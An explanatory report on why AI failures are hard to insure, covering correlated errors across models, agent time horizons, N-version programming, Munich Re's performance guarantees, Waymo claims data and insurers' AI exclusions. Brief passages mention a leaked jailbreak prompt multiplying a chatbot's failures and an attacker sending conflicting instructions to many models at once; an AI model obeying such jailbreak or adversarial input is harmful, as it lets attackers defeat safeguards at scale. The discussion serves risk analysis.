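Most risks fall somewhere between independent houses and houses that always flood together. Let ρ be the correlation between any two cases, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For n cases that each fail with probability p:

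variance of the number of failures = n · p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Each of the n cases contributes its own variance, p(1 − p). Each case is also paired with the n − 1 others, and each of these pairings adds ρ · p(1 − p). The number of pairs grows with the square of n, so in a large pool even a small correlation accounts for most of the total variance.

With its 1% failure rate, the skin classifier fails on about 100 of 10,000 photographs, with a standard deviation of about 10 if the failures are independent. A correlation of 0.01 between failures on different photographs multiplies the variance by about 101, which raises the standard deviation to about 100, as large as the expected number of failures.

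A bigger pool would hardly help. As n grows, the standard deviation of the failure rate levels off at √(ρ · p(1 − p)), about one percentage point here. With a correlation ρ of 0.01, 10,000 photographs spread the risk only as well as 99 independent ones, and no number of photographs could spread it better than 100 independent ones.

A correlation this small can be hard to notice. Suppose the classifier's failure rate is 0.9% in 99 batches out of 100 and 10.9% in the remaining one, perhaps because the cameras have malfunctioned. The average is still 1%, and the correlation is 0.01. An insurer would see about 90 failures in an ordinary batch of 10,000 and about 1,090 in a bad one. But there is a 60% chance that the first 50 batches would include no bad one, in which case the insurer would reasonably conclude that the failures were independent.

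### One model and many inputs

An insurer can pool the failures of a fixed model without knowing where its fixed failure region is, provided that inputs arrive independently from a stable distribution. Under these conditions, the failures are not correlated, even though the model has the same weaknesses every time. The skin classifier, for example, fails on 40% of photographs taken in poor light. But if each new patient independently has a 1% chance of sending a dim photograph, one patient's misdiagnosis does not make the next patient's photograph any more likely to be dim. The number of failures then varies exactly as much as it would if the errors were scattered at random.

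The insurer does need to know the failure rate. If it thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the number of failures it might see in 10,000 photographs has a standard deviation of about 51, because all the photographs share the same unknown rate. This kind of correlation shrinks as the insurer learns the rate. After 2,000 photographs, it should have seen about 10 failures if the rate is 0.5% or about 30 if it is 1.5%, and it can adjust its prices.

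Pooling breaks when many inputs enter a failure region at once, as can happen under distribution shift. If a phone manufacturer changes its camera software and 20% of photographs come out dim, the classifier will fail on about 850 of the next 10,000.

A model update can have the same effect by creating a new failure region among inputs that used to be safe. Waymo's school-bus fault came with its software releases, so it affected the whole fleet during the same weeks. Flo and Rudolf planned to ask customers whether their products would switch to a new version of a language model without checks. The discussion of *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay about rare failures, includes the example of Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader in American shares. A trading firm normally spreads its losses over a huge number of trades, but on 1 August 2012 a mistake in deploying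 new software sent unintended orders to the real market for about 45 minutes, and the losses ruined the firm.

An adversary can make a pool's past failure rate a poor guide to future failures, even if the model stays the same. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past a chatbot's refusals. In a billion uses, the developer should expect about 100 failures. If someone posts one of these prompts online and it makes up one use in 10,000, a billion uses will include 100,000 failures unless the developer blocks it first. The earlier rate measured how often people came across such prompts by accident, so it no longer predicts failures once people can copy one.

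### Do past losses still apply?

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists six conditions for insuring a risk, including that losses are independent and that the insurer can assess how likely and how large they are. Flo and Rudolf, who spoke to 15 people in the industry, report that insurers regard past claims as the best evidence for assessing losses.

A claims history helps only if future losses arise in the same way as past ones. Death rates do change. In *Don't Ask AI to Make Life-and-Death Decisions*, an opinion piece in Undark, the computer scientist Samantha Kleinberg points out that median life expectancy for people born with cystic fibrosis has risen by more than 15 years since 2014. But death rates for whole populations usually change gradually, whereas a developer may replace a model several times a year.

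Replacing a model may change which inputs fail much more than it changes how many fail. An insurer with failure records for one of D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers could have predicted another's total failures quite well on ordinary photographs, but less well on pixelated ones. The old records would presumably be even less reliable for predicting the total failures of a new model with a different design and different training data.

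### Which group does a case belong to?

Using past data also means deciding which past cases count. Suppose a clinic has a dim photograph taken with an old phone, along with the following records.

| Group | Errors | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 100 of 10,000 | 1% | 0.8–1.2% |
| Photographs in poor light | 40 of 100 | 40% | 30–50% |
| Poor light and an old phone | 3 of 4 | 75% | 19–99% |

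The new photograph belongs to all three groups, and each failure rate is correct for its group. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between the groups the reference class problem. Narrower groups are more relevant to the photograph but contain fewer cases, so their rates are less certain. The narrowest possible group contains only this photograph. Its failure rate is either 0 or 1 because the classifier is deterministic, but there are no earlier cases from which to estimate it.

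The choice of group matters less for predicting a total, because the 1% rate gives the right number of failures as long as the mix of photographs stays the same. But a nurse deciding whether to retake this photograph should prefer the 40% figure to the 1%.

An insurer can also be wrong about the total if its customers know more than it does. If it charges every clinic for a 1% failure rate, the policy is a bargain for a clinic where 20% of photographs are dim, because the classifier fails on about 8.5% of that clinic's photographs. If such clinics supplied half of the insured photographs, the average failure rate would rise to nearly 5%. Statistical methods can guarantee an error rate for each of several groups, but someone still has to choose the groups.

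### When a few losses dominate

So far, we have assumed that every failure causes the same loss. Pooling also requires that the average loss be finite and not come mostly from a few enormous losses. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical fire insurer that collects $2.5 million a month. About once every N^1.5 months, it has claims of around N million dollars, so claims of $5 million come about once a year and claims of $25 million about once a decade.

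The essay concludes that the insurer's expected loss is infinite, but this depends on how one reads the rule. Suppose that claims of at least N million dollars come once every N^1.5 months, for every N from 1 upwards. The average monthly claim, in millions of dollars, is then:

1 + ∫ N^(−1.5) dN, from N = 1 to infinity, = 1 + 2 = 3

The insurer loses only half a million dollars a month on average. The average loss becomes infinite if the exponent is 1 or less. With an exponent of 0.5, claims of at least $25 million would come every five months and claims of at least $10 billion every 100 months. The essay gets its infinite loss by treating N^(−1.5) as a probability density. This is equivalent to an exponent of 0.5, which does not fit the frequencies in its own example.

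Even when the average is finite, pooling can work slowly. If the exponent is 1.5, the insurer's claims have infinite variance, and halving the typical error in an estimate of the average takes about eight times as much data, instead of the usual four. Months with claims of at least $25 million make up less than 1% of all months but account for a fifth of the average cost, so an insurer that was lucky in its first few years could badly underestimate its losses.

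Several commenters on the essay object that real losses have a ceiling, since no insurer pays more than the combined limits of its policies. A ceiling does make the average finite. With a $10 billion ceiling and an exponent of 1.5, the average monthly claim would hardly change, at $2.98 million. With an exponent of 0.5, it would be $199 million, and doubling the ceiling would raise it by about 40%. The insurer would then be basing its price on the largest possible claims, with which it would have little or no experience. A ceiling also limits only what the insurer pays, so the victims or the government bear the rest of the damage.

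The essay's main argument resembles Littlewood and Strigini's point about software bugs, that fixing problems as they appear removes the frequent ones first. A fire insurer that eliminated the most frequent fires first would still face the largest ones, and would have lost the moderately large fires that might have warned it. The essay makes the same argument about self-driving cars. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a problem, the essay counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where problems can occur. There are only about 1.2 billion different sets of six, but that is still far too many to fix one at a time.

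One commenter replied that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely. The author agreed that, in practice, most of these problems are separate rare events with limited consequences, and that their combined frequency is what matters. Such failures are hard for a developer to eliminate but easier to insure, because pooling works well for many small, unrelated failures.

### The survival curve of an AI agent

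Actuaries often draw a survival curve, which shows what share of a group is still alive at each age. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, produces a similar curve for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks and plots each agent's success rate against the time people need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%.

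Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents follow the simplest possible survival curve. In his model, an agent has the same chance of ruining a task during each minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material, with the 50% horizon, T₅₀, as its half-life:

success rate on a task of length t = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

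Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. The 80% horizon is the length at which the formula gives 0.8:

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀

The 99% horizon is only about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps and that failing any one ruins the whole task, which would mean agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

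Ord's model, which predicts 80% horizons about three times shorter than 50% horizons, fitted early results fairly well. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15, a ratio of 0.25. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, reports that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, on the original set of tasks, METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Ord's model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

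Varied difficulty could explain this gap even if the model is right about every single task. Imagine that 30% of tasks are of a kind on which the agent has a half-life of 20 minutes, while its half-life on the rest is 10 hours. The overall success rate is:

0.3 × 2^(−t / 20) + 0.7 × 2^(−t / 600), with t in minutes

This gives 80% success at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, matching METR's figures. As tasks get longer, a growing share of the agent's successes come from the easier kind, so the overall hazard, or rate of failure per minute, seems to fall. Demographers see the same effect when the frailest members of a population die first. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote.

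The choice of curve also affects the numbers. METR fits the following formula to each agent's results, where β determines how steeply success declines:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

The two horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58, which is a very gradual decline. Because one curve must fit tasks of every length, unexpected failures on a few short tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon, while successes on a few long tasks raise the 50% horizon.

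In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his claim that the hazard is constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible survival curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. Its parameter k equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is lower if the hazard falls. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, so Claude Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. Ord had expected this model's k to be lower and closer to the human value, which would have explained the gap, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. Ord called this puzzling and suggested that noise might be responsible. METR's formula fits slightly better than Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

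Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that neither curve can show whether the hazard falls during a task. He proves that whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant but different hazards could produce METR's curve exactly. Tasks whose hazards rise could also produce it, if they vary enough in difficulty. The gap for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore no evidence that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

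Zhao proposes testing whether the hazard is constant by running the same task repeatedly. If it is, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long, because squaring 2^(−t / T₅₀) has the same effect as doubling t. This remains true after averaging over tasks of different difficulty. In METR's original data, two runs both succeeded more often than single runs did on tasks twice as long, for all five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5. On certain assumptions, this suggests that the hazard rises during a task. It could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. The result was weaker in METR's newer set of tasks. It disappeared there for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on.

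Varied difficulty can therefore account for the whole gap between the two horizons, but we cannot tell from the available data how much of the gap comes from the fitted curve. For pooling, the agreement between runs matters more than the shape of the hazard. In the imaginary mixture above, an agent given 100 different 27-minute tasks would complete about 80, with a standard deviation of 4. If a company picked one of these tasks at random and ran the agent on it 100 times, the expected number of successes would be the same, but the standard deviation would be about 27, because the correlation between runs is 0.43. Real agents also tend to get the same result when they repeat a task. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% predicted if runs were independent.

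### Programs that fail together

If copies of one model share weaknesses, a possible remedy is to use several different systems. Software engineers proposed this decades ago and called it N-version programming. Separate teams write programs to the same specification. All the programs run on each input, and the majority answer is used. If each of three programs fails independently on 1% of inputs, at least two of them fail on only about 0.03% of inputs.

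In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence. They had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same program without communicating with one another. The program decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. When Knight and Leveson ran the versions on a million random inputs, the versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

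Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation a year earlier. They gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Even if two programmers work entirely separately, the chance that both their programs fail on an input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The programs fail independently overall only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose half of all programs fail on each input in a hard 1%, while 0.5% of programs fail on each of the other inputs. A typical program then fails on about 1% of inputs.

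| | One program fails | Two programs both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs equally difficult | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Some inputs harder | 1% | 0.25% | 0.5% |

Voting reduces the failure rate by a factor of more than 30 when all inputs are equally difficult, but only halves it when difficulty varies. On inputs that more than half of the programs get wrong, voting makes failure more likely.

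*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed an initial test. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 made no errors. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

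Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Programs written by different companies' agents in different languages made this mistake and often failed on the same inputs.

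Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. However, more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which the other two programs in a vote could outvote. Voting did much less to remove the shared mistake. The published counts imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on largely the same 419 inputs, so a randomly chosen program had a 38% chance of having this fault. The chance that at least two of three programs had it, enough to win the vote, was still 31%.

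### Shared errors among language models

Many companies now build on a small number of language models, so their losses could coincide even if they choose different suppliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. In a collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

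They also simulated a job market with 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these shared rejections are presumably legitimate, since a poorly qualified applicant should rank low with every firm.

Such overlap limits what companies can gain by consulting several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A majority vote of 15 independent models, each right only 75% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time.

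The same problem affects numerical estimates. Averaging n estimates with correlation ρ between their errors multiplies the error variance by [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65 on the measures least affected by extreme cases. At that correlation, averaging all 15 would reduce the typical error by only 18%, compared with 74% if the errors were independent. Errors were not noticeably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models.

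*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cited typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This comparison may exaggerate how much the models have in common. A forecasting error is the difference between the forecast and what happened. If two good forecasters both give several events a 10% chance and one of the events occurs, both will have a large error on that question without having made a mistake. The human figures also come from other research, so the questions may have differed.

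### Is it only that some questions are hard?

The studies differ on how to interpret shared errors. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, programs fail together without influencing each other, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Language models might fail together for the same reason, or they might share flaws because they learned from similar text or their developers copied one another's methods.

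*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used. It estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question and possible answer, then measured the remaining agreement. Most of the correlation in the collection of 71 models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a self-published study of 395 models, found the same pattern. After a similar adjustment, the median agreement between models fell from 0.498 to a remaining correlation of −0.018.

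Jo and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are independent. Researchers usually have no outside measure of difficulty, so they infer it from how many models fail. If all the models share a flaw, the questions that expose it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the leftover correlation was close to zero, although these models probably have a lot in common. The correlation appeared once they added models from other companies, which could answer some of the questions that had looked hard. They saw the same pattern with 40 classifiers of the same type that predicted people's incomes.

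They also prove that a sufficiently flexible notion of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors. In the extreme case, a question's difficulty is just a list of the models that get it wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid some of this by using only models other than the two it is comparing to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide. That helps if only those two share a flaw, but not if all the models do.

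Jo and colleagues found clearer evidence in a larger collection of 451 mostly open models. The models fell into two distinct groups that matched who had developed them and how, and differences in skill between subjects did not explain the split. Zinner's results suggest a weaker effect. He tested ten models on 1,500 new questions, and they still failed together slightly more often than difficulty predicted. But in his larger collection, the models that failed together mostly came from different developers.

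An insurer estimating its possible losses does not need to settle this dispute. If a question misleads ten companies' models, all ten may make a claim, whatever the reason. The reason matters to someone trying to reduce the correlation. A shared flaw might disappear in a model built differently, while a question that is hard for every model would require a person or a reliable source of information.

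Tests on ordinary questions are also little help in predicting what happens when something goes wrong for many models at once. When Zinner gave models instructions that severely conflicted with one another, they failed together 4.3 times as often. He cautions that this does not show how common such situations are in real use. But an attacker who found such instructions could send them to every company's model on the same day.

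## How do insurers price AI failures in practice?

### Guarantees on a model's performance

Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), issued its first policy on a machine learning model, a fraud detector, in 2018. Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, reports that the product, aiSure, had few buyers at first, but that Munich Re formed a dedicated team in 2021 as more companies adopted AI.

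In the main version of Munich Re's AI insurance, a company that sells an AI model promises its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re covers the compensation if the model falls short. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a fraud detector guaranteed to catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the cover requires no legal liability, so a customer does not have to show that anyone was negligent.

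Mosaic, a Bermudian insurer that works with Munich Re, offers up to €15 million of this cover. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reports that each policy states its own threshold. For example, a property valuation model might have to come within 10% of the final sale price, or a quality-control system might have to detect 95% of defects.

Before selling a policy, Munich Re examines how the developers built the model and how they monitor and update it. It then uses records of past predictions and outcomes to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by a Munich Re underwriter, lists stress tests and checks on how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. According to Emerj, Munich Re's Michael Berger says the team estimates a probability distribution for the chosen performance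 measure and uses it to set the guarantee.

*Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Munich Re and Oxford, presents a way to estimate the probability that the true value falls within a given distance of a model's numerical prediction. An insurer could use this to estimate how often a house will sell within 10% of its valuation. The researchers also tested the method on inputs that differed from the training data.

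### What the insurer is really pricing

Suppose a bank expects 10,000 fraudulent transactions a year, and a fraud detector misses 1.5% of them on average. The seller guarantees that it will miss no more than 2%, and the insurer pays $1,000 for each miss beyond the 200 that the guarantee allows. If the failure rate stays at exactly 1.5% and the misses are independent, the detector will miss about 150 transactions, with a standard deviation of 12. The chance of more than 200 misses is below one in 10,000, so the insurer would almost never pay.

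The risk comes from changes in the failure rate. Suppose the rate varies from year to year around 1.5%, roughly following a normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of the yearly failure rate | Chance of more than 200 misses | Average yearly payout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0.01% | Almost nothing |
| 0.3 percentage points | 6% | $860 |
| 0.6 percentage points | 21% | $7,100 |

All three detectors are equally accurate on average, but doubling the variation in the failure rate multiplies the expected payout by about eight. This helps explain why Munich Re bases the premium on the stability of a model's performance as well as its quality.

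The payout in this example depends only on how many transactions the detector misses, so the insurer does not need to know which ones. Prosiegel describes an insured model as "a portfolio of predictions with a statistical error rate" and the cover as protection against errors above the expected number. The seller or its customers bear the errors up to that number, and the insurer bears the risk that the failure rate rises. The insurer can reduce this risk by covering many different models, as long as they do not all get worse in the same year.

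Knowing where a model fails still matters if customers differ. The skin classifier would meet a guarantee of at most 2% errors on average, but if the guarantee applied to each clinic separately, the insurer would have to pay out for clinics with poor lighting. By checking subsets of the data, Munich Re can find such differences before it sets a price.

Some policies require the insurer to judge individual cases. Munich Re's *aiSelf* describes cover for a bank that uses its own AI models to value houses before it lends. Munich Re pays for a loss if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. After a loss, the insurer must decide whether a person would have valued the house correctly, but it does not have to predict which houses the model will value wrongly.

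### Stricter conditions for generative AI

A chatbot's answers are harder to judge than a fraud detector's, because a bank eventually finds out whether the detector was right. The same chatbot may also do well at one task and badly at another. Munich Re therefore proposes testing a generative model on a single specified task, with clear limits on what users can ask and an agreed definition of a false or harmful answer. The test should cover the whole range of inputs or a representative sample. The insurance then pays if the model falls below the agreed standard and someone suffers a loss.

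To estimate the risk that a model will leak private data, Munich Re suggests simulating many attacks and counting how many succeed. This measures how well the model resists those attacks. An insurer would also need to know how many attacks to expect and whether attackers would concentrate on the ones that work.

Most sellers of AI products do not control the underlying language model. If its developer releases a worse version, every product built on it may perform worse at once. Munich Re says it can change the guarantee or the price in response, or pause the cover when it expects or detects a significant decline. Pausing protects the insurer from many claims at once, but it removes the customers' protection when their systems are most likely to fail.

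### Insurance claims against driverless cars

Insurers have much more experience with cars than with language models, and they can compare driverless cars directly with human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re has made this comparison with Waymo in two studies of liability claims, which are requests for payment from people who blame the insured driver for damage or injury.

The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix, over which Waymo (2023) reported no bodily injury claims. According to Carrier Management (2023), the comparison group was privately owned cars driven by people between 2016 and 2021, adjusted for mileage and postal area. This group had over 600,000 claims from more than 125 billion miles. Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims per mile.

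The second study extended the record to 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo (2024) said the benchmark was based on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. The table uses the claim counts from Waymo's announcement, which Human Progress quotes. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
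|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78–95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72–99% |

At the human rate in this table, the cars in the first study would have had about four injury claims on average, with about a 2% chance of none. The absence of claims was therefore already fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars caused fewer injury claims, but it could not show how many fewer.

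People report crashes to insurers more often and more consistently than to the police, and a liability claim also gives some indication of fault. Waymo's crash rates include crashes regardless of fault, which may be one reason the 92% reduction in injury claims is larger than the 82% reduction in injury crashes.

The evidence still has limits. Waymo was a partner in both studies. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results, so the insurer did not know how much, if anything, it would have to pay. The 25.3 million miles are also only about a ninth of the distance Waymo's cars had driven by March 2026.

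A premium depends on the cost of claims as well as their number, and claim counts do not measure cost. The counts are also of little use for estimating the risk of a bad software release that affects every car, like the one behind Waymo's school-bus violations.

### Insurers add exclusions

While some insurers were designing cover for AI, many were already providing it unintentionally. If a chatbot gives negligent advice, an ordinary professional liability policy may pay for the damage because it does not mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. S&P Global (2023) reported in December that the industry had not yet imposed exclusions specific to generative AI. Munich Re warned soon afterwards that insurers had priced their traditional policies without allowing for AI failures, which could be systematic.

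AI exclusions followed in 2025 and 2026. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compiled them in May 2026 from public filings and trade press, and its main examples are below. General liability insurance covers a business that injures someone or damages their property. Verisk drafts standard policy wordings that American insurers can adopt.

| Who introduced the exclusion | Type of policy | What it excludes | Timing |
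|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | General liability | Claims arising out of generative AI | In effect from 1 January 2026 |
| W. R. Berkley | Claims against directors, professional errors and failures of fiduciary duty | AI in general (an "absolute" exclusion) | Filed in late 2025 |
| W. R. Berkley, in a separate filing | General liability and other lines | The use, deployment or development of AI | Before Verisk's wording |
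| Insurers of design professionals | Professional errors | Specifications, drawings and code that AI generated | From January 2026 renewals |
| AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia | Varies | Varies | Filed in 2025–2026 |

A filing does not show how many policies contain the exclusion. It may also be unclear which losses the exclusion applies to. The researchers listed 55 ways in which AI could cause a loss and judged that Berkley's first exclusion clearly applied to 39 of them and Verisk's wording to only three, though they warned that a broad reading of "arising out of" could include many more. Analysts at Evercore ISI named Chubb, AIG, Zurich, AXA XL and Allianz as the insurers most exposed to AI losses. The researchers expected wider exclusions from this group but had not found filed wording to confirm them.

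One reason for the exclusions is that insurers had not charged for the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage in March 2026. The report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest because it sells AI insurance, but its authors also include people from established insurers. The report cites a count of about 800 AI-related lawsuits by American consumers in 2025, up 140% in a year. It regards the exclusions as a sensible correction, but one that leaves businesses without protection.

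Insurers also have trouble pricing AI failures because the losses can be correlated. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price a mistake by an AI provider that affected many customers at once. Chubb tells customers in a guide for risk managers that AI losses may become "more correlated and systemic".

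New policies have appeared alongside the exclusions. Armilla began selling AI liability cover in April 2025 and raised its maximum to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC, which launched publicly in July 2025, advertises up to $50 million. The study paired 55 causes of loss with 26 insurance products, and insurers had taken a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They claimed to provide cover in 53% of these and excluded it in 20%, and their position was ambiguous in 28%. The 53% figure is an upper limit, because the researchers counted advertised cover without reading the contracts.

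Insurance cover does not closely match the most common AI failures. Seven products advertise protection against model drift, a gradual decline in performance as the world changes, but a collection of 3,054 public AI incidents contains no example of it. Only three advertise protection against deepfake fraud, the most common type of recent incident. Public records probably miss much of the drift, since a slow decline rarely makes the news. Drift is also easier to insure, because the buyer and the insurer can agree beforehand on how to measure it.

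### How dangerous is the shared risk?

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* argues that the failure of a widely used model would violate several conditions that insurance depends on. Claims would arrive together, their total would grow with the number of customers, and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case.

Trout and colleagues also take this risk seriously, because three providers supply over 80% of deployments. But they give reasons why one provider's failure might do less damage than that figure suggests. Each provider runs several families of models, which may fail in different ways. Most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and developers fix weaknesses quickly. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread across many systems, but none had yet caused a major loss. For now, insurers manage the risk by excluding large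 failures at AI providers and limiting each policy to tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues consider this reasonable for a new market but expect the stakes to rise as agents handle more transactions and interact with one another.

A backup model is most useful when the main model visibly stops working. Trout and colleagues note elsewhere in their report that agents often fail silently and keep producing plausible but wrong results. A company that does not notice the errors has no reason to switch to the backup. Switching may not help either, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

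Insurers have long covered correlated losses, such as damage to thousands of houses from a single hurricane. They use catastrophe models, which simulate many possible years of storms and add up the damage to every insured building in each year. From the results, an insurer can estimate the loss it should expect to exceed only once in 100 or 250 years. It can then limit its policies in the most exposed areas and buy reinsurance for losses it could not pay alone. Cyber insurers already use similar models for the failure of a large cloud provider.

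The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can supply such a model with good inputs. A hurricane has a measurable wind speed and path, and past storms show how often to expect one. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* argues that a faulty model update has no obvious scale of severity and no outside event to mark its start. Trout and colleagues add that nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same providers. Insurers could collect that information by asking their customers. Estimating how often a major failure will occur is harder because none has happened yet.

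Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a simple formula for the part of the risk that pooling cannot remove. Suppose that a shared failure occurs with probability q in a given year. Let A be the average loss per policy in an ordinary year and B the average in a year with a shared failure. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss approaches:

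q(1 − q)(B − A)²

If q is 1%, A is $1,000 and B is $100,000, the expected loss per policy is $1,990, but the standard deviation is about $9,850 however many policies the insurer sells. If the insurer pays at most $5,000 per policy in a year with a shared failure, the expected loss falls to $1,040 and the standard deviation to about $400. The insurer can then price the policy much as it would an ordinary one, but its customers would bear an average of $95,000 each in such a year.

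### Better data and better prices

To make losses easier to estimate, Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database of incidents and near misses that records the model involved, the cause and the cost of each. They cite a project in which American insurers and anaesthetists pooled malpractice claims to find out what was harming patients. Anaesthetists who adopted the recommended practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, although other changes in medicine may have contributed.

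American competition law allows insurers to pool claims data, but each insurer may prefer to keep its own data to set better prices than its rivals. AI developers have even less reason to volunteer embarrassing near misses, so Trout and colleagues argue that governments should require companies to report severe incidents. A shared database would also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate the length of task agents can complete doubles about every four months, so claims from a year ago may involve much less capable systems. They therefore want insurers to supplement past claims with regular tests of the systems they insure.

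Xu and colleagues propose to set prices from records of what an agent actually did. Their program reads an agent's log and scores each action, mainly by whether anyone could undo it and how much it could affect. Simply reading a file scores zero. The program combines the scores into a claim probability, p, then estimates the cost from the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy:

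expected claim = p × v × (1 − r) × average insured loss

Here v discounts for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss, and r is the share the customer agrees to bear. The insured loss is the part above the deductible, up to the policy's limit. For example, a $60,000 loss with a $10,000 deductible and a $40,000 limit gives an insured loss of $40,000. If p is 1%, v is 0.8 and r is 10%, the expected claim is $288.

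In a simulated group of customers, this method reduced the average pricing error from about $17,700 to $569. When everyone paid the same price for the same product, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. The customers who overpaid would presumably leave. However, Xu and colleagues calculated the "true" losses with their own rules, which favours a pricing method that uses the same rules. The evidence from real behaviour was weaker. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the risk score had an AUC of only 0.637, while random guessing would score 0.5.

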